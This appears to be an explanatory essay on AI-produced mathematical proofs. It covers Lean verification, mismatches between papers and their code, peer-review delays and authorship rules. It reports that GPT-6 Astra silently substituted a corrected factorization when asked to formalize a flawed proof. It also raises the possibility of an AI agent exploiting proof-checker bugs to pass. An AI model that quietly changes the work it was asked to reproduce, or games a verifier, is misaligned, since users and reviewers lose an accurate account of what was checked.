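William Thurston made the argument behind these complaints in a 1994 essay that Tao quotes. He measured mathematicians' success by whether their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math", and denied that they are trying to meet a quota of theorems.

In the coin example, suppose Lean has confirmed that people can pay every amount from 8 up with coins of 3 and 5, but nobody has read the proof. Mathematicians would then know only that one fact. Someone who understood why three payable amounts in a row are enough could also solve the problem for coins of 3 and 7, where 12, 13 and 14 are payable and so is every larger amount. Lean's check therefore completes the work if the purpose of a proof is to establish that a statement is true, but leaves much of it undone if the purpose is to understand why.

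Tao argues that authors should not publish a result unless they can convincingly show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would treat a proof that nobody can explain as incomplete, even if Lean has verified it. Levent Alpöge would probably fail this test for now, since he admits he has only a limited grasp of some of the mathematics in his proof.

Thurston's argument explains well why mathematicians value proofs, but some of a theorem's value doesn't depend on anyone understanding its proof. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, for example, all the results that depend on it hold, whether or not anyone can follow the 17 million lines of its proof. A forecaster who counts true theorems can therefore use the date Lean accepted the proof, but one who counts publishable papers has to use the date when somebody can write a paper about it.

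### How a Lean-checked proof can mislead

People who hear that Lean has checked a paper tend to assume three things, any of which can be false: that the formal statement means the same as the paper's theorem, that the code follows the paper's argument, and that the checking program works.

Mistranslations, like the one that allowed negative numbers of coins, can change what a statement means, and so can Mathlib's own conventions. Mathlib defines division by zero to give zero so that users don't have to prove that every denominator is nonzero, which makes "1/0 = 0" a theorem in Lean. If a conjecture contains a fraction whose denominator can be zero, a careless translation might be easy to prove, or false, for a reason that has nothing to do with the conjecture. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, told The Indian Express that such "junk"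 theorems are one reason not to treat a Lean proof as the final word on what a result means.

Even when the statement is right, the code may prove it by a different argument from the one in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a small example. The theorem is that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x\ge -1$. They wrote a wrong proof, which factors the polynomial as

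$$(x-1)(x+1)^2$$

At $x=0$ the polynomial is 1 but this product is −1, so the factorization is wrong. They gave the proof to GPT-6 Astra and asked it to write the same argument in Lean. The model used the correct factorization, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, without flagging the change, and Lean accepted the result. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted it would have concluded that the original proof was right.

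The checker may also have a bug. Lean relies on a small program, its kernel, to check every step of a proof. Joachim Breitner, who develops software for Lean, writes that for years people found very few serious bugs in the kernel. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding such bugs, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike of discoveries in the kernel and in other checkers. Some people began to wonder whether an AI agent might exploit a bug when that was easier than writing the proof. Breitner has not yet seen an agent try this without being asked.

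### The Navier–Stokes paper and its code

Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found two places where OpenAI's 166-page paper and its Lean code differ. One concerns a step that solves an equation for an unknown function. Here $F$ is the function on the known side, $N^{-1}F$ is the solution, and $\|F\|_{C^m}$ is the largest size reached by $F$ and its derivatives up to order $m$. The paper has

$$\|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m}\le C_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+4}}$$

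In words, four extra derivatives of $F$ are enough to control the solution. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs five.

The argument splits $F$ into waves, each with a frequency $k$. Solving the equation can enlarge a wave by a factor of about $1+|k|$, and each extra derivative of $F$ reduces it by the same factor. With four extra derivatives, the waves shrink like $(1+|k|)^{-3}$. In two dimensions, the number of waves with $|k|$ near $n$ grows in proportion to $n$, so together they contribute about $1/n^2$, and the sum over all $n$ is finite. The Lean proof differs by using a fifth derivative, so its waves shrink like $(1+|k|)^{-4}$. This makes the sum converge more easily but gives a weaker result.

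The other mismatch is larger. The paper bounds a quantity involving the pressure to show that two solutions of the equations must be the same. The Lean code uses a different method to prove a different bound, which includes a term for how steeply the fluid's velocity varies. The paper's bound has no such term. Bastounis and colleagues say the two bounds are hard to compare.

They described their concerns to GPT-6 Astra, which agreed with each one after about three minutes. Its agreement is weak evidence, because they had told the model what they suspected. But they also worked through the paper and the code by hand, and they print both versions of each formula so other experts can compare them.

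These mismatches are a natural result of how AI systems formalize proofs. The system reads the paper, writes a version in Lean, and revises it until Lean accepts it. Lean checks only whether the code proves the theorem, so the system isn't penalized for abandoning the paper's argument. If that argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding another one. Translating the code back into English doesn't avoid the problem, because someone would have to check that translation too.

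OpenAI replied, according to Hindustan Times, that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. This is plausible, and Hansen himself thinks the code accurately reflects a solution. OpenAI also says only that its code repository formalizes the paper's "results", which could be done with different arguments. But if OpenAI is right, Lean's acceptance of the code doesn't verify the arguments in the 166 pages that mathematicians have been struggling to read. They could spend weeks on a step that no machine has checked. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong, and they recommend that it go through the same peer review as any other. A Lean proof therefore won't shorten the publication lag much for a paper like this one unless somebody has matched the proof to the text.

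Their study also contains a theoretical result that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether any given computer program will ever stop, which no program can do in every case. This result deserves less weight than the two examples because it concerns all possible texts, and a task that is impossible in general can still be manageable for a particular paper.

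### Yang–Mills and Riemann

Outsiders could not check any of OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof until 10 November, when the committee of five physicists declared itself satisfied and published the Lean code, which is about a million lines long, according to Mint. The physicists had checked that the formalization corresponded to the problem. They wrote that "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language. Neither they nor OpenAI had released that proof or explained why not.

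Much therefore depends on whether the physicists judged the formal statement correctly. A formal statement that a physical theory exists must define what such a theory is and which conditions it must meet, and any of these definitions could contain a mistake. Mathematicians can at least check for mistakes, because the code is public.

The Riemann hypothesis was safer in this respect. Its formal statement is about one function and was already in Mathlib, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* describes, so Alpöge and Claude did not choose the wording. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file after Alpöge released the code, and two comparison tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement.

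Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of further checks. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that a rebuild on a machine with no network connection exactly reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte exported proof. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

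Alpöge released the code with only a four-page note instead of a conventional paper (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Reading the code at one line every ten seconds, for eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take about 24 years. According to ENTER.CO, Litt called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human understands it yet.

| | Navier–Stokes | Yang–Mills existence | Riemann hypothesis |
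|---|---|---|---|
| Proof in ordinary language | 166 pages | 1,147 pages | None, only a four-page note |
| Lean code | Yes | About 1 million lines | About 17 million lines |
| What the public can see | Paper and code | Code | Note and code |
| Who checked it | Mathematicians who compiled the code; Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of it with the paper | Five physicists | Lean and Mathlib communities, Sutherland, Rubinstein and dozens of others |
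| How well people understood it | Very little by late September | The committee did not claim full understanding | Nobody did, according to Litt in November |

The Riemann proof is the longest and least understood of the three, but people probably have the most reason to believe its theorem, because the theorem's statement was already public and many people ran the checks independently.

The number of lines of Lean code is a poor guide to how long people will need to understand a proof. The short unit distance proof needed more code than the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof. Much of the code may formalize known mathematics that Mathlib lacks, so the new ideas in the 17 million lines could still fit into a paper of normal length.

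Existing human work could help readers too. The Yang–Mills proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, so specialists who already know those methods won't have to start from nothing. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, told Mint that with "ten Balabans" people would have finished by the 1990s.

### More checkers

The best protection against bugs in a proof checker is to have several programs check the same proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in different languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. If two checkers each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting a particular false proof, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both accept it is one in a million.

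Even independent checkers follow the same logical rules, so a flaw in those rules could fool all of them. Breitner wrote a checker called con-leche to deal with this. It is one of two checkers used on the Riemann proof that come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one, as long as ordinary set theory contains no contradiction. Both worked on an exported list of proof steps, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), a Japanese news item, gives con-leche's running time as a little over three minutes.

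Fast formalization by AI could remove a large part of the publication lag for some papers. When Thomas Hales submitted his proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, referees at *Annals* spent years on it and could not certify the whole proof. The Indian Express reports that formalizing it later took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) cites a 2005 estimate that programmers needed about a week to formalize each textbook page. At that rate, the 166 pages that OpenAI formalized in 17 hours would have taken more than three years.

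When a proof comes with Lean code and people trust that the formal statement matches the theorem, checking whether the theorem is true may now take only days. Proof checkers don't shorten the time people need to write a readable paper or editors need to decide whether a result matters, and they can't help with results nobody has formalized. OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts after a sign error in one invalidated an argument and a construction that the other two used.

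### Shorter proofs

Mathematicians quickly reworked OpenAI's proof about Landau–Siegel zeros. Ben Green's version appeared within two weeks of the release, and Kevin Barreto's three-page version within about a month. Barreto says his proof became shorter because he was trying to use more elementary methods. According to Quanta Magazine, a competition to find the simplest proof is emerging in place of the old race to be first.

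This is the strongest evidence that understanding doesn't have to be slow. It took people weeks, using public AI models. But this case may have been easier than most, because number theorists had spent decades on the question, knew what to look for, and started from a paper in ordinary language. Navier–Stokes has been harder. Seven weeks after that release, mathematicians at the Royal Society meeting were still complaining about papers that were almost impossible to read.

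A shorter proof should shorten the publication lag because referees can read it faster. But the time spent simplifying it also counts towards the lag, and an author may hesitate to submit while better versions keep appearing. The work of simplifying the Riemann proof has barely started. Rubinstein had posted a draft explanation by 22 November, according to unwire.hk.

### AI explanations

AI systems that write unreadable proofs may also help people understand them. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales, who produced one of the simpler proofs about Landau–Siegel zeros, told Quanta Magazine that he generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks an AI to explain the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and goes back with more questions when he gets stuck. He compares this to asking a human author to explain a paper.

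Max Weinreich, who opposes all use of AI in mathematics, thinks such explanations can leave people with a false sense of understanding. In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), he points out that Tao's "digestion" of the Jacobian counterexample reported ideas that Tao got from an AI. He compares the mathematician's role to that of a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The novice is sure to win one game or draw both, but only by relaying the grandmasters' moves. Weinreich also argues that people come to understand an argument by writing it up themselves, and that close reading is no substitute.

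His comparison fits somebody who copies out an AI's summary much better than it fits Kerr, who has to reconstruct the details. But it is a good reason to test understanding directly, as Tao's rule about giving an expert talk would. Tao has a related worry that AI prose often explains trivial steps at length and new ones too briefly, and that even polished text can hide where the difficulty lies. He says that struggling through Jean Bourgain's difficult papers as a young man taught him how Bourgain thought.

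If explanations like those Kerr uses are reliable, they could shorten the publication lag by helping authors write readable papers and helping referees follow them. The lag will shrink less if journals insist that authors really understand the proof. Weinreich notes that explaining a whole paper to a suitably sceptical audience often takes a graduate course, so a journal that demanded this would add months to the lag, even if a machine had found the proof quickly.

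## How AI-made proofs reach journals

In May 2026, Axiom Math claimed that five leading journals had accepted papers based on AxiomProver's proofs. This is the best-known evidence that AI-made proofs can pass peer review, but it is hard to check because the Axios report names no journal, theorem or date. The company also mentioned papers under review, eight papers on arXiv and six more in progress.

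### The accepted papers

The proof of Fel's conjecture is the best-documented case, since a co-author's publication list places it in the *Journal of Combinatorial Theory, Series A*. An automated news summary in Chinese, traeai's *Annals of Acad. Rom. Sci*, reports that a Romanian journal unconnected with *Annals of Mathematics* accepted *Reciprocals of Partition Polynomials* (2026). The summary also calls this Axiom Math's first paper, although the company had posted others three months earlier. Without confirmation from the journal, the summary is weak evidence that the paper was accepted.

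It matters which papers the journals accepted because AxiomProver's role varied widely. The system proved the main theorem of *Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026) after receiving its statement in ordinary language. In *Reciprocals of Partition Polynomials*, it proved six conjectures that other mathematicians had posed and found a counterexample to one statement as they had printed it. But the draft it received for *A quadratic form generalization of rational dinv* (2026) already contained the proofs, and for *Chebyshev quotients, Demazure multiplicities, and Dyck-path models* (2026) it formalized mathematics that people had written. If the five journals accepted papers like the one on rational dinv, they accepted theorems that people had proved, accompanied by Lean files, and a forecast about theorems proved by an AI system would still be open.

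A machine proof can also be correct but not new. Axiom Math's *Dead ends in square-free digit walks* (2026) reports that AxiomProver received a problem without its answer, found the formula and proved it. The paper acknowledges that Mirsky had already obtained this result in 1947. A referee who knew Mirsky's paper would have had a good reason to reject this one.

The five acceptances came quickly. On 7 February, in Nguyễn's thread *AxiomProver solves an open problem* (2026) on a forum for Lean users, David Michael Roberts counted four preprints that mentioned AxiomProver. If these were submitted around that date, any that are among the five accepted papers passed review in under four months. Another user, Thomas Browning, called Axiom Math's announcement about Fel's conjecture "slightly overhyped". A specialist journal still accepted the result. Specialist journals accept many theorems that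 interest few people.

Newer results have had little time to reach journals. Axiom Math lists twelve from August to October 2026, nine with links to arXiv and three with links to Hexagon, a newer repository. None has a link to a journal.

As of early December, nobody seems to have announced that an AI-made proof had been submitted to *Annals of Mathematics* or accepted there. Journals keep submissions confidential, so *Annals* could have one under review. Timothy Gowers thought the unit distance proof deserved acceptance there, which is good evidence that the result was publishable, but his opinion can't resolve a forecasting question that requires an acceptance.

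### How long review takes

The American Mathematical Society reports every year on how long journals take to process papers. *Do We Still Need Mathematical Journals?* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the median time from submission to acceptance for four journals in the report for 2025. The medians range from 12.2 months at *Advances in Mathematics* to 17.0 months at the *Annals of Applied Probability*. The four journals do not include *Annals of Mathematics*.

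Some journals are much faster. London Mathematical Society's *BLMS and JLMS* (2025) reports that the society's *Journal* cut the time from 321 days to 265 after reorganising its editors. Communications in Mathematics' *Statistics* gives a median of 102 days for 2025, and the journal's median for part of 2026 was 96 days.

These figures cover only the journal that finally accepted the paper. *Communications in Mathematics* rejected 64 of the 87 papers it decided on in 2025, and an author who tries another journal has to start the wait again. A quick rejection from the *Journal of the London Mathematical Society*, which takes a median of 38 days to reach a first decision, adds little more than a month, but a rejection after a full review can add a year.

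### A proof finished in May 2026

Suppose that somebody finishes a proof on date $F$, takes a time $w$ to write it up, and submits it to a journal that takes a time $r$ to accept it. If other journals reject it first, after times $x_1, x_2$ and so on, the acceptance date is

$$A=F+w+r+(x_1+x_2+\dots)$$

Writing up an AI-made proof can take only weeks. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Harlev (2026) describes using AI to solve a significant open problem in queueing theory. He and his advisor then spent three weeks refining the proof until the argument flowed naturally and the new ideas stood out.

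Writing the paper can take longer when the proof exists only in Lean. *Almost all primes are partially regular* says that the authors have to understand the code, reconstruct the ideas and decide which routine details to leave out. The resulting text may not look much like the machine's proof, according to *Record compositions of alternating permutations and noncommutative symmetric functions* (2026), a later AxiomProver paper.

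The table shows dates for a hypothetical paper. It assumes that the proof is dated 15 May 2026 and that the first journal accepts the paper. Three weeks is Harlev's figure, and six months is a guess for a proof that is hard to digest.

| Journal | Time from submission to acceptance | Accepted, with a three-week write-up | Accepted, with a six-month write-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Communications in Mathematics* | 102 days | September 2026 | February 2027 |
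| *Journal of the London Mathematical Society* | 265 days | February 2027 | August 2027 |
| *Advances in Mathematics* | 12.2 months | June 2027 | November 2027 |
| *Analysis & PDE* | 14.4 months | August 2027 | January 2028 |
| *Algebra & Number Theory* | 16.4 months | October 2027 | March 2028 |
| *Annals of Applied Probability* | 17.0 months | November 2027 | April 2028 |

The same proof could therefore count as published in September 2026 or in April 2028. One rejection after a year of review would move the later date to April 2029. Even without a rejection, about half of accepted papers take longer than the median.

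The first acceptances will make journals look faster than they are, because any 2026 proof already accepted must have had a short review. The paper on Fel's conjecture appeared on the co-author's list less than five months after the preprint's date, well under half the median review time at *Advances in Mathematics*. Most of the year's other proofs, if submitted at all, would still be under review at journals with ordinary review times.

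Forecasters should also work backwards from a predicted publication date to a submission date. The Metaculus question about a program listed as an author in *Annals* had a median of December 2028. If *Annals* took 17 months to publish the paper, somebody would have to finish and submit it by July 2027.

### Kepler and abc

Journals have struggled with computer proofs before. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced his proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres. He and his student Samuel Ferguson had combined a long written argument with extensive computer calculations. *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees. After several years, the referees said they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the calculations.

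*Annals* published a version of the proof in 2005. Hales had meanwhile started a project to produce a formal proof. His team completed it in 2014, and *Forum of Mathematics, Pi* published their account of it in 2017. A forecast about journal publication would have resolved seven years after the announcement, and one that required a complete computer check would have resolved after sixteen.

In 2026, a Lean proof has often arrived before anyone submits a paper, rather than after. If Hales's referees had received a formal proof in 1998, they could have spent their time on the written argument and on whether the formal statement was the right one. That would probably have saved years, though less time if they had first had to work out what the argument was.

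Journal acceptance doesn't always settle whether a theorem is true. Shinichi Mochizuki posted four preprints in 2012 that claimed to prove the abc conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of two numbers and their sum. A journal accepted them in 2020, but experts remained unconvinced, according to ScienceAlert's *Epic 600-Page Math Proof Is About to Be Published*. *ABC implies that Ramanujan's tau function misses almost all primes* (2026) still treats the conjecture as unproved. AxiomProver proved that paper's main theorem in March 2026 by assuming the conjecture. A forecasting question that relied on journal acceptance alone would have counted the abc conjecture as proved in 2020.

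### More papers for the same referees

AI is making papers much easier to write than to referee. Harlev reports that monthly arXiv submissions have almost doubled since 2025 in the most affected areas of mathematics, which include combinatorics. He doesn't know how much of the increase is worthless and how much comes from people solving real problems faster, but referees have to read both kinds of paper.

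*On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) describes submissions to SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms for which Kretschmer helped select papers. The conference received about 50% more submissions than expected. Of the 42 papers assigned to him, at least 12 were poor and relied heavily on AI. He could dismiss half of these at once, but the rest took more work. One received good scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages and not noticed that the later proofs had no substance. Another came from people who admitted they had never read it. They wanted to see whether it would fool the referees, and planned to use the reviews to train their paper-writing model.

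Unlike a conference, which has a fixed deadline, a journal can let a queue build up. If a journal can handle 100 papers a month and begins to receive 150, after a year it will have 600 papers waiting, which is six months' work. Editors can prevent this by rejecting more papers at a glance, but they risk misjudging them because good prose, which misled Kretschmer's experts, is no longer a reliable sign of a good paper.

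Referees were already scarce. *Communications in Mathematics* requested 334 reviews in 2025 and accepted 23 papers, about 15 requests for each accepted paper, though some of those requests were for papers it rejected and some people probably declined. Goldman is considering giving up refereeing and will no longer spend hours checking papers by hand for journals that forbid him to use AI.

Some venues now limit submissions. Harlev mentions new quotas at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and at the journal TMLR. In October 2026 the preprint server arXiv introduced a limit of two papers a month. At that rate, one person would need about 30 years to post the roughly 720 manuscripts that OpenAI released that month. Journals can consider papers that were never on arXiv, so the limit affects publication dates only indirectly. It might lead to earlier publication if authors who can post only two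 papers a month become choosier about what they write up and submit.

### Proofs that nobody submits

A paper that nobody submits to a journal will never be published in one, however long forecasters allow for the publication lag. Academics have strong reasons to submit, because universities hire and promote them partly on their publications. A company that wants to show what its model can do has less reason to submit, because it gets most of the benefit when it announces the result.

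Axiom Math is an exception. Its founding mathematician, Ken Ono, told Axios that the company concentrates on "journal mathematics" and produces readable proofs alongside Lean versions. This may be why the first reported acceptances involve Axiom, although other companies have announced more famous theorems. The number of accepted papers therefore depends partly on which companies choose to submit.

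Neither of the two claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, Levent Alpöge's Lean code and Alessandro Masullo's draft, was ready for a journal when it appeared. In a complaint reproduced on Off the Kuff, Masullo's former supervisor, Brian Conrad, said it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. An editor might agree and ask for a paper that somebody can explain.

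The million-dollar prize gives Alpöge a reason to write a paper, because the Clay Institute requires publication before it makes an award. But its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided what to do, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. If it decided the proof didn't qualify, Alpöge would lose an important incentive to publish. Metaculus's question on an independent AI solution would stay open in any case, since Alpöge supplied some of the ideas.

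Companies that do submit may face demands for revision. One of the ten results that OpenAI announced in August improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in very high dimensions. The proof depends on an argument that is presented as new but appeared in a 2016 paper, according to Scientific American. Miller, a co-author of the 2016 paper, considers this effectively plagiarism and says that it "points to research misconduct". A dispute about misconduct could delay a paper for much longer than the few minutes it takes to add a citation.

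### Lean certificates and AI referees

A Lean proof can replace part of the referee's work if the journal checks it properly. *AXLE* (2026), which describes a set of online tools for Lean, warns that a file may compile without proving the intended theorem. Lean lets users define their own notation and add new axioms, so a system could prove a weaker statement under the same name. A stricter test rejects any proof whose statement differs from the one in a separate problem file.

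The paper on rational dinv gives instructions for this kind of test. Readers choose the version of Lean, paste in the two files and run the check. An editor could do this before looking for a referee. The tool is reliable only if nobody has used Lean's more advanced features to insert unchecked claims, so a journal that distrusted the authors would need a stronger checker, such as Comparator.

A certificate may also cover less than the whole result. Nine days after Alpöge announced his proof, Axiom Math extended the method to two large classes of number systems. Its 73-page paper came with about 1.33 million lines of Lean, but the formal proof takes three published theorems as axioms, according to Inc. Russia. Referees would have to confirm that the Lean versions of those theorems match the originals. Nobody had peer-reviewed the work by then, and the method it extended had no conventional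 paper.

A larger library would make such gaps rarer. In November Axiom Math announced that its AI agents had formalized the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry and related subjects. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the agents turned its 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean. Authors in algebraic geometry could build on these results instead of formalizing or assuming them, which may help a field where certificates have been hard to produce.

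Authors can also save referees time by stating exactly what Lean has checked. *A log-concavity criterion for finite nonnegative linearization* (2026) does this unusually well. Its supplement lists the Lean version of each result and the places where the Lean proof takes a different route from the written one. It also lists the parts that have no formal version, such as comparisons with earlier literature, so a referee can start with those.

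The same preprint says that GPT-6 Pro reviewed its results and that this "is not human peer review". Goldman would trust such a review more than his own. If journals agreed, the part of refereeing that takes months could take days. But an AI reviewer shares some of an AI author's weaknesses, and if a journal's referees all consulted the same model, their reviews would not be independent.

Some improvements don't require AI. The London Mathematical Society has already saved 56 days, mainly by changing how its editors divide the work, though full automation might save much more.

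### Authors and disclosure

Many journals follow the guidance of the Committee on Publication Ethics, which since 2023 has held that an AI tool can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for a paper. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* argues that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how it came about. A journal that accepted both positions could not list anyone as the author of a fully AI-generated paper.

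Axiom Math's solution is to have people write and sign the article and explain in an appendix what the machine did. This is consistent with both positions, but it leaves the Metaculus questions about an AI author and an AI-written paper unresolved. Forecasters who expect the *Annals* question to resolve by 2028 are assuming that either these rules will change or an editor will ignore them.

Readers also need disclosures to tell which accepted papers count as AI contributions. *An asymptotic Jensen-Polya criterion for GRH* (2026) states clearly that its author devised the strategy, AxiomProver carried out the detailed calculations and chose the parameters that completed the proof, and ChatGPT helped edit the text. The author accepts responsibility for the whole paper. Axiom Math's summary, however, mentions only that AxiomProver formalized the results. Someone who relied on that summary would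 classify the paper as human mathematics with a formal check and miss that the AI had done part of the proof.

Kretschmer wants journals and conferences to require detailed statements of this kind. SODA required disclosure, but he found the policy too vague to be of much use. Authors who broke it rarely faced a penalty, and only a few of those who followed it gave enough detail to help. Enforcement is difficult because a referee usually can't prove that an author used AI. Strict rules might also encourage people to hide their use of AI, especially if they fear that referees will be harsher on AI-assisted work. Journals could then publish many AI-made proofs that no one could count.

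### Are journals still needed?

Goldman, a research director at the French research agency CNRS, thinks mathematics could do without journals. He considers five purposes they are meant to serve. Repositories such as arXiv already spread results and record who found them first. Journals are also meant to guarantee that proofs are correct, but he says many referees leave a paper for months or years, then skim the introduction and write a hasty report. He says journals don't help readers choose what to read either, since specialists usually know how good a paper is before a journal publishes it. The remaining purpose is to help judge people for jobs, promotions and funding.

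Recent events support his point about speed. In October Axiom Math posted a version of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis for a large family of number systems. According to the company, the Fields medallist Manjul Bhargava used it the next day to make a major step towards a well-known conjecture by Artin. A journal with a median review time of 12 months or more would have published the result far too late for Bhargava to use it so soon.

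Goldman is less convincing on correctness. Hales's referees did much more than skim, and the editors Greiffenhagen interviewed valued refereeing even though they knew it was fallible. Mathematicians outside the field also can't rely on what specialists know from seminars. He concedes that journals may still be worth having to help readers choose what to read, and that an acceptance is one of the few times mathematicians hear that they have done good work.

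He suggests using arXiv for papers that people have digested and Hexagon for raw material. For a forecast, a proof on either site would still count as a preprint, even if everyone in the field had read it and accepted it as correct.

Harlev would rather change what journals reward. He argues that if they give credit mainly for solving a problem first, the best strategy is to solve as many problems with AI as possible and spend little time on the writing. Anyone who refuses risks losing both the result and the job to someone faster. During his own three weeks of refinement, he began to worry that somebody else would publish first. He wants journals to state which kinds of contribution they value now, and hiring committees to do the same in the current round of appointments.

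Either reform would change what a publication date measures. A journal that asked for new explanations instead of new theorems might reject a proof it would have accepted in 2025. If universities stopped counting papers, as Goldman hopes, many mathematicians would have little reason to submit their AI-assisted proofs.
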